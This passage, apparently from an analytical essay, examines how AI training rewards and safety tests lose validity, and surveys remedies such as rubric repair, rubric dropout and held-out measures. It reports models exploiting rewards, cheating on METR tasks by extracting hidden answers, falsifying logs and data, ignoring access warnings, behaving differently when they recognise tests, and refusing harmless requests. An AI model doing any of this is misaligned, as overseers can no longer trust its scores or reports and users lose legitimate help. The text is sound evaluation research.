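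ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained with a reward for playful, nerdy language. It produced only 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. When staff compared replies to the same tasks, the reward tended to favour those that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant variance, because a reply can be nerdy without mentioning goblins.

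The habit also spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy instructions as in replies written with them. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own replies as examples for later training helped spread the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

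This evidence is stronger than the evidence about flattery because OpenAI inspected the suspected reward directly, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data as part of the same repair, so we can't tell from any later decline how much each step helped. The word "goblin" is also easy to search for, whereas staff might take much longer to notice if a reward for harmlessness favoured some unhelpful way of expressing concern.

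### When a model recognises a test

The thumbs ratings and the Nerdy reward caused problems when they were used as training targets. A safety test can lose its validity even if nobody trains a model to pass it, because the model may behave differently when it recognises it is being tested.

A model might give out dangerous steps in 2% of the conversations it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. The test will show a harm rate of 8.4% if the model recognises a fifth of the prompts, and 3.6% if a later version recognises four-fifths. Users will still get dangerous steps 10% of the time, because their requests aren't tests. The test's score therefore varies with how realistic its prompts look, which has nothing to do with harmlessness.

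Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this kind of recognition can increase during training. They studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They used tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of replies whose written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model had not trained on these tests, so it had not simply learned to recognise them from practice.

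OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) returns to the same run and adds several qualifications. On capability tests, mentions of being tested stayed at zero throughout. The model also did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly, so training may have changed how readily it raised the subject rather than its ability to recognise a test. Its behaviour did not always change either. On a test of whether a model gives a review board a false copy of its earlier survey answers, the rate of bad behaviour ended up about where it started. However, the earlier study found that remarks about being tested did influence how often the finished o3 misbehaved.

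Safety training made the results harder to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the late stage of this run and the released o3. Remarks about grading or monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have still been responding to oversight but stopped mentioning it. OpenAI says it can't yet distinguish these explanations.

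It is also uncertain why the remarks became more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that reinforcement learning itself is the main cause, because attending to the grader helps a model score well under almost any reward. If so, Campbell's law would need extending, since training on one set of scores could spoil a test that nobody had used as a target.

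### Better behaviour and more recognition

By 2026, developers were reporting these measurements in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had each model write a new final turn, while another language model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged seriously bad behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models.

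OpenAI checked whether test recognition could explain the improvement by excluding every task on which either model showed signs of it. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't come only from recognition visible in the written reasoning, but the models may also have recognised tests without writing it down. The same card reports that Astra's reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

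Apollo was more cautious about its own results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days with the model, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

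Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI relied on. They compared a test of whether models respect warnings, such as a message denying access to a file, with similar situations in real coding work. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

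The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised that it was a test. They succeeded 46.1% of the time overall, and 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the test's purpose. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. The situations that led to the wrong guess may also have been harder for other reasons.

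These results make the models harder to compare, because the gap between test and use varied by 27 points across the six. If two models' test scores differ by less than that, the difference might disappear in use. The improvement from Sol to Astra on a test of the same name was larger than 27 points; Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small outside experiment from November, found the effect that people usually fear, which is that a model behaves better when told it is being tested. The experiment gave two Anthropic models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. Cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Changing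 a single line isolates a cause much better than comparing two system cards. But the author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and telling a model that it is in a test may not have the same effect as letting it work this out.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model recognises a test without relying on what the model writes. Its investigators examine the model's internal activity and judge whether treating the situation as a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% with Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Readers can't correct the safety scores using the 43% figure alone.

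Counting how often a model's outputs mention being tested can mislead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model's outputs mentioned testing less often than its predecessor's did. Other analysis suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. A developer who relied on the count would have thought the tests had become more trustworthy.

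### One model, three time horizons

The same difficulty arises in tests of ability, where success might seem easier to define. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software tasks that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. When METR (2026) tried to do this for GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

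The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Each method of scoring attempts that involved cheating has a flaw. Counting them all as failures may understate a model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding an answer rather than for doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed, and the upper limit of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

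METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The case shows that a score can become nearly uninterpretable when a model can earn it by cheating as well as by solving the task. It doesn't show that training on METR's tasks had made them a worse measure, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how much a model cheats.

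A scoring choice can also change which model scores higher on a rubric. In the Astra system card, GPT-5.5 scores 58.4 on HealthBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 55.6. But GPT-5.5's answers were about a third longer, and long answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. After this adjustment, Sol leads 57.0 to 56.5. Which model answers health questions better depends on how much of the extra text was useful.

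Outside evaluators are not always fully independent. OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was partly reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour too. It partly credited OpenAI's practice of keeping the model's written reasoning out of the reward. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Astra's results just over two months later are consistent with either that explanation or a real improvement.

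More recent independent figures are open to the same doubt. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and says it funds its own public assessments. Gray Swan measured how often released models exploited a gap in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. But according to OpenAI's own card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

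## Which remedies keep a score informative

It is hard to tell whether a model recognises its tests once it has been released, so it is better to protect a score before and during training. Some remedies mainly address gaps in the rubric, and others address errors in applying it.

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on gaps in the rubric | Effect on errors in applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the rubric and repair it | The rubric | Fills those an attacker finds | Reduces them by making vague criteria explicit |
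| Write down what to avoid | The rubric | Fills those someone thinks of | Little |
| Score a random subset of criteria | The training | None | Makes them harder to exploit |
| Add criteria as the model changes | The training | Fills those visible in the model's replies | Little |
| Stop early | The training | Limits the damage, given a measure that detects it | The same |
| Regrade with other judges, same rubric | The measurement | None | Detects them |
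| Grade without the rubric | The measurement | Detects them | Detects some |

### Attacking the rubric first

A developer can have a language model try to cheat a rubric before any training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. One model writes a reply meant to satisfy every criterion and still fail the user. If the judge gives it full marks, another model, which can't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious. If it is, a repair model rewrites the criteria, the judge checks that the bad reply now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the rewrite kept the sound criteria. The loop runs for up to seven rounds, but stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted repair.

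In one example, a rubric that checks only whether a reply names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to a reply that puts Paris in Asia. The invented harmlessness rubric would be just as easy to exploit. When a user asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, the attacker could politely decline, add a helpline number and score 1.0.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired replies, counting how often the better reply got the higher score. Average accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics taken directly from a language model, 74.0% for the best competing method, and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. Repair helped less on the safety pairs, raising accuracy from 89.9% to 91.6%. But three of the four competing methods lowered it, and one of these, which splits criteria into finer ones, reduced it to 80.9%, so a more detailed rubric is not necessarily better for values.

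The repairs worked less well when the attacker only described possible faults without writing out a bad reply. Average accuracy was 71.7%, and accuracy on safety fell to 88.2%, below that of the unrepaired rubric. Yang and colleagues think that repairs for unconfirmed faults can penalise good replies.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models with the rubrics, and the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares replies. A rival method won slightly more often there with Qwen2.5-7B (40.0% against 39.6%), but after an adjustment for length, the repaired rubrics led by 33.6% to 31.9%, so the rival had gained partly by producing longer replies. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which seems right, because results for finished models don't show whether the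 score stayed informative during training.

The main weakness is that the same language model attacks the rubric, confirms the faults, makes the repairs and reviews them. A fault that the model doesn't classify as one will pass every stage, which is a bigger problem for a rubric on harmlessness than for one on geography.

### Writing down what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the problem was rubrics that mostly reward a reply for including things, so one remedy is to add criteria about faults. The evidence for this remedy is mixed, since Gunjal and colleagues saw no change when they removed all their pitfall criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that deducting points is the wrong approach, because a model can earn them back on other criteria.

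Its method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A reply gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and doesn't trigger a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". Suppose the invented rubric had a clause that cancelled the credit for all three criteria if a reply gave dangerous steps. The polite reply that gave instructions for an assault and a helpline number would fall from 0.5 to 0, while the rude refusal would still score 0.5. The refusal to discuss kitchen knives would also keep its score of 0.8, unless someone thought to add a clause for it.

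The paper tested this on medical conversations with Qwen3-4B, using two sets of criteria. The first was HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. The second, which doctors had agreed on and which was not used in training, measures whether the reply gets the main decision right for the user.

| | Detailed criteria | Doctors' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
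| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary rubric training | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model with ordinary rubric training replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. The ProRubric model met both in about half the length.

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that ordinary training lost. The paper treats the remaining loss as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the detailed criteria. Still, a developer who cared mainly about the doctors' criteria would have done better not to train at all. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one mark, as in Gunjal and colleagues' most successful method, is simpler and helped about as much, recovering nearly 40% of the loss. In all of these comparisons, a language model rather than clinicians applied the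 doctors' criteria.

The most practical part of the paper may be a check that requires no training. It edits the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and records how the reward changes. Under the ordinary reward, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky medical test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Under ProRubric, recommending the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2. A developer could check a harmlessness rubric the same way, by adding helpline numbers to replies or removing the refusal and recording how the score changes.

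### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric unchanged but removes a random share of its criteria from the reward at every training step. The same subset applies to all replies to a prompt, so the algorithm can still compare them. The method requires no extra grading because the judge grades the full list anyway.

The hope is that a trick aimed at one criterion will get a less steady reward than a broad improvement. Suppose two replies each beat their group's average by 6 points, one by gaining all 6 on a single criterion and the other by gaining 1 on each of six criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of staying in, both replies have an expected lead of 3. But the first reply's lead is either 6 or 0, a standard deviation of 3, while the second reply's lead has a standard deviation of about 1.2. The paper offers this as an intuition, not an established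 explanation.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and every 20 steps the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded replies to separate test questions. These are its scores for the largest model, Qwen3-8B:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
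| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changes the peak in medicine and mostly slows the later decline. In science, the run with half the criteria dropped still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a later average of 27.7, slightly worse than dropping none.

The medical evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. With the 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the later average from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run of the same set-up scored only 23.1. No other dropout setting has a second run. The largest model's science gains are bigger than the gap between those two runs, although each gain comes from a single run.

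A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria restate one requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three one time in eight, while block dropout removes them half the time. In the paper's six comparisons, block dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain came from the setting with repeated runs, where independent dropout was ahead by 1.1 points in the earlier pair of runs.

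A random subset of a rubric's criteria cannot include one that nobody wrote. With a rubric about values, the subset may also leave out the most important criterion. If half the criteria in a long harmlessness rubric were dropped at random for each update, "declines to give the harmful steps" would be missing from about half the updates, and in those a courteous set of instructions could score as well as a courteous refusal. The paper mentions exempting essential criteria but does not test this.

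### Revising the rubric as the model changes

Another approach is to write criteria against bad habits after the model develops them. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares replies from the model in training with replies from an earlier version. It lists differences the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, about eight for each prompt. One example is "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration."

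Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this to help. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers that limit, but the proof doesn't establish whether the criteria a language model suggests are part of true quality.

These are the results on AlpacaEval for Qwen2.5-7B:

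| | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Fixed rubrics plus a general list of requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Rubrics revised by comparison with the previous version | 55.0 | 30.4 |
| Rubrics revised by comparison with the untrained model | 54.0 | 31.5 |

Most of the rise from 46.4 to 55.0 disappears after adjusting for length. Training on fixed rubrics produced no gain after this adjustment. Revising the rubrics helped a little, though one version of the revision method was no better on this measure than an unchanging general list. The revised rubrics did better than that list on the other tests, including a multiple-choice science exam, where the scores were 38.1 and 36.6.

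*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports. At each step, a language model read several of the reports and wrote new criteria for their strengths and faults. For instance, if the model copied passages word for word, which made its citations look accurate, a new criterion could penalise the copying. Without these updates to the criteria, the trained model scored up to 2 points lower on average across the test benchmarks, and the gap widened as training continued. The paper also found that a higher training reward did not necessarily bring better test results.

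To keep the list short, Shao and colleagues discarded added criteria on which all the replies scored the same and kept those on which replies differed most. This is efficient because a criterion that every reply meets provides no training signal at that moment. But every reply might meet a safety criterion because the criterion is working. Shao and colleagues also kept a permanent set of initial criteria, and a developer training for harmlessness would want to include the refusal of dangerous steps in that set.

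Both methods can miss a fault that all the replies share. If every refusal already contains the American helpline number, comparing refusals won't reveal it. Revising the criteria also changes the training score from one step to the next, so a developer needs a fixed measure to see progress. Rezaei and colleagues used human-written rubrics as that measure and kept the new criteria out of them.

### Knowing when to stop

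Stopping early is the simplest remedy, and it was very effective in the dropout experiments. Runs without dropout peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, while runs with dropout later averaged 30.1 and 57.4. A developer who could recognise the peak would have gained more by stopping there than by adding dropout and continuing to train.

It is hard to recognise. The self-internalization gap is one easily computed signal, but it depends on the rubric and so reproduces the rubric's mistakes. Limiting how far the model moves during training doesn't always preserve the benefits either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored the score on the doctors' criteria only once the model had stopped learning.

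### Keeping a measure out of training

Stopping training at the right moment therefore requires a reference measure. If that measure is meant to reveal gaps in the rubric, it must use different criteria from the rubric or none at all. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used the same judge to apply both sets of medical criteria, so the difference in criteria must explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. The measured loss was smaller when the judge came from the same model family as the training judge, which is a reason to choose a judge from a different family.

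The same logic supports OpenAI's stated practice of not showing a model's written reasoning to automated graders during training.

A measure kept out of the training algorithm can still influence the developer's decisions. Suppose a developer trains ten candidate models, scores each on a held-out harmlessness test and releases the best. The test has become a mild target. The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the candidates come from the same population and their true quality and the test's errors follow independent normal distributions.

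On average, the highest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the population's mean. Part of that lead is luck. If the test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences, then

$$\text{expected true lead} = 0.8 \times 1.54 = 1.23$$

If scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, the winner will typically score about 77.7 but have a true score of about 76.2. This assumes that the candidates come from the same population and differ in quality. If they were equally good, every difference between their scores would be error, and the winner's true lead would be zero.

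Choosing the winner is still sensible, because it is probably better than average, but publishing 77.7 as its score would be a mistake. If the errors come from which questions happened to be on the test, a fresh set of questions gives a fairer estimate. Fresh questions won't help if the judge overrates helpline numbers, because the selection will then favour models that supply them. Luck also adds more to the winner's score as the number of candidates grows. With 100 candidates, the winner's expected lead is 2.51, of which 0.50 is luck.

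A developer who adjusts the training after each disappointing result and then reruns the same test comes closer to training on that test. An audit test in schools would lose its value in the same way if teachers began to plan lessons around it. One precaution is to keep a final test that nobody looks at until the developer has chosen a model.

### A validity argument for the harmlessness rubric

No single remedy shows that a score means what its name suggests. Following Kane's approach, a developer can write out a validity argument and decide in advance what would count against each claim. Here, the argument would need to support the conclusion that training on the rubric makes the model less likely to contribute to serious physical harm while leaving it just as helpful with everything else.

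| Claim | Evidence before training | Evidence during training | Result that calls for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criteria cover harmlessness | Attack the rubric with harmful and harmless requests | Experts read replies without the rubric | A bad reply outscores a good one: revise the criteria |
| The scoring ranks replies sensibly | People compare pairs of replies | People compare the newest high-scoring replies | No weights fit their choices: replace the weighted sum |
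| The judge applies the criteria correctly | Compare its verdicts with human labels, including on misleading replies | Other judges regrade the same replies | They reject a growing share of its new credits: replace the judge |
| A higher score means better behaviour | Edit replies and see what moves the score | Track harm and over-refusal separately | The score rises while either gets worse: stop |
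| The improvement holds in ordinary use | Collect realistic tasks, other languages and unusual phrasings | Test on them but never train on them | Only familiar prompts improve: narrow the claim |
| The behaviour is what people meant | Ask people who endorse the original sentence about sample replies | Show them the trained model's replies | They reject the behaviour: revise or drop the rubric |

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a way to gather the evidence on scoring. Each time someone prefers one reply to another, that choice rules out some sets of weights. For example, anyone who prefers the rude refusal to courteous instructions with a helpline number rules out the invented rubric's weights, because declining would have to weigh more than courtesy and the helpline number combined, and in that rubric it doesn't. The paper applied the method to the recorded choices of 80 evaluators.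 A person's choices can rule out every set of weights, in which case no weighted sum of those criteria can represent that person's judgement. The paper found that even weights that fit a person's choices needed checking against further comparisons.

Tracking harm and over-refusal separately requires a stopping rule. Suppose the untrained model wrongly refuses 6 of 200 harmless requests, and the developer decides to stop if that number exceeds 12. If the true rate stays at 3%, each check has less than a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the true rate rises to 10%, a check will catch it more than 90% of the time. But a check will miss a doubling to 6% more than half the time, so a developer who considers that unacceptable needs to test more requests.

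An average can also hide who bears the cost, so the developer should look at several groups:

- people whom a user might hurt, who never see the reply
- users with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as crime novelists and cooks
- users outside the United States, for whom an American helpline is useless
- people of particular nationalities, if the model refuses questions about them more often
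- users in distress, who may get a correct refusal that makes matters worse

When one of these groups does badly, the developer can train again with one criterion changed to find out whether the rubric is responsible.

Technical checks most easily miss the last claim in the table. A rubric can satisfy experts and still differ from what people meant when they agreed that an assistant should not help people hurt others. The developer could show those people replies from the trained and untrained models, in random order and without scores, and ask whether each reply is what they meant. The sample should include refusals of harmless requests, such as a question about kitchen knives, because people may approve of caution in principle but object when they see it applied to such requests.

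If most of the people consulted reject the same behaviour, the developer has probably misread the sentence and should revise the rubric. If they disagree with one another, perhaps because some think "hurt" includes cruel remarks, separate scores would show the disagreement better than a single score. Their approval doesn't prove that a behaviour is harmless, since people can like a reply for bad reasons. The developer should also keep their approval out of the reward, unlike the thumbs-up ratings used in GPT-4o's April 2025 update.

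The developer should stop using the rubric as a training target if a revised version fails the same check, or if experts disagree so much about which replies are harmful that no reference measure is possible. The rubric could still help describe models not trained on it.

### Whether this costs too much

A developer might object that these remedies would slow every training run and that small companies couldn't afford them. Some of the costs are real. Repairing a rubric takes several rounds of calls to language models for every prompt, and a training set may contain thousands of prompts. Expert readers are also expensive, since two people who each spend five minutes on each of 200 replies need about 33 hours in total.

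Running the automated checks on a small sample at intervals keeps their cost down. The medical training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 replies per prompt, which made 153,600 replies to grade. If a developer added a judge that cost twenty times as much per reply, roughly the price difference in *Rubric Dropout*, and had it grade 300 replies at six points in the run, the judging bill would rise by about 23% and the cost of the whole run by a smaller percentage. Editing a few hundred replies to see what changes the score costs even less and can prevent a wasted run.

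Under Kane's approach, a modest claim also needs less evidence. To show that it has trained a model to refuse more politely, a small company needs little more than a second judge and a check that the model doesn't refuse more often. It needs the full argument only if it wants to call the model harmless. If it can't gather the evidence for that, it can still report that the model's refusals are more polite.
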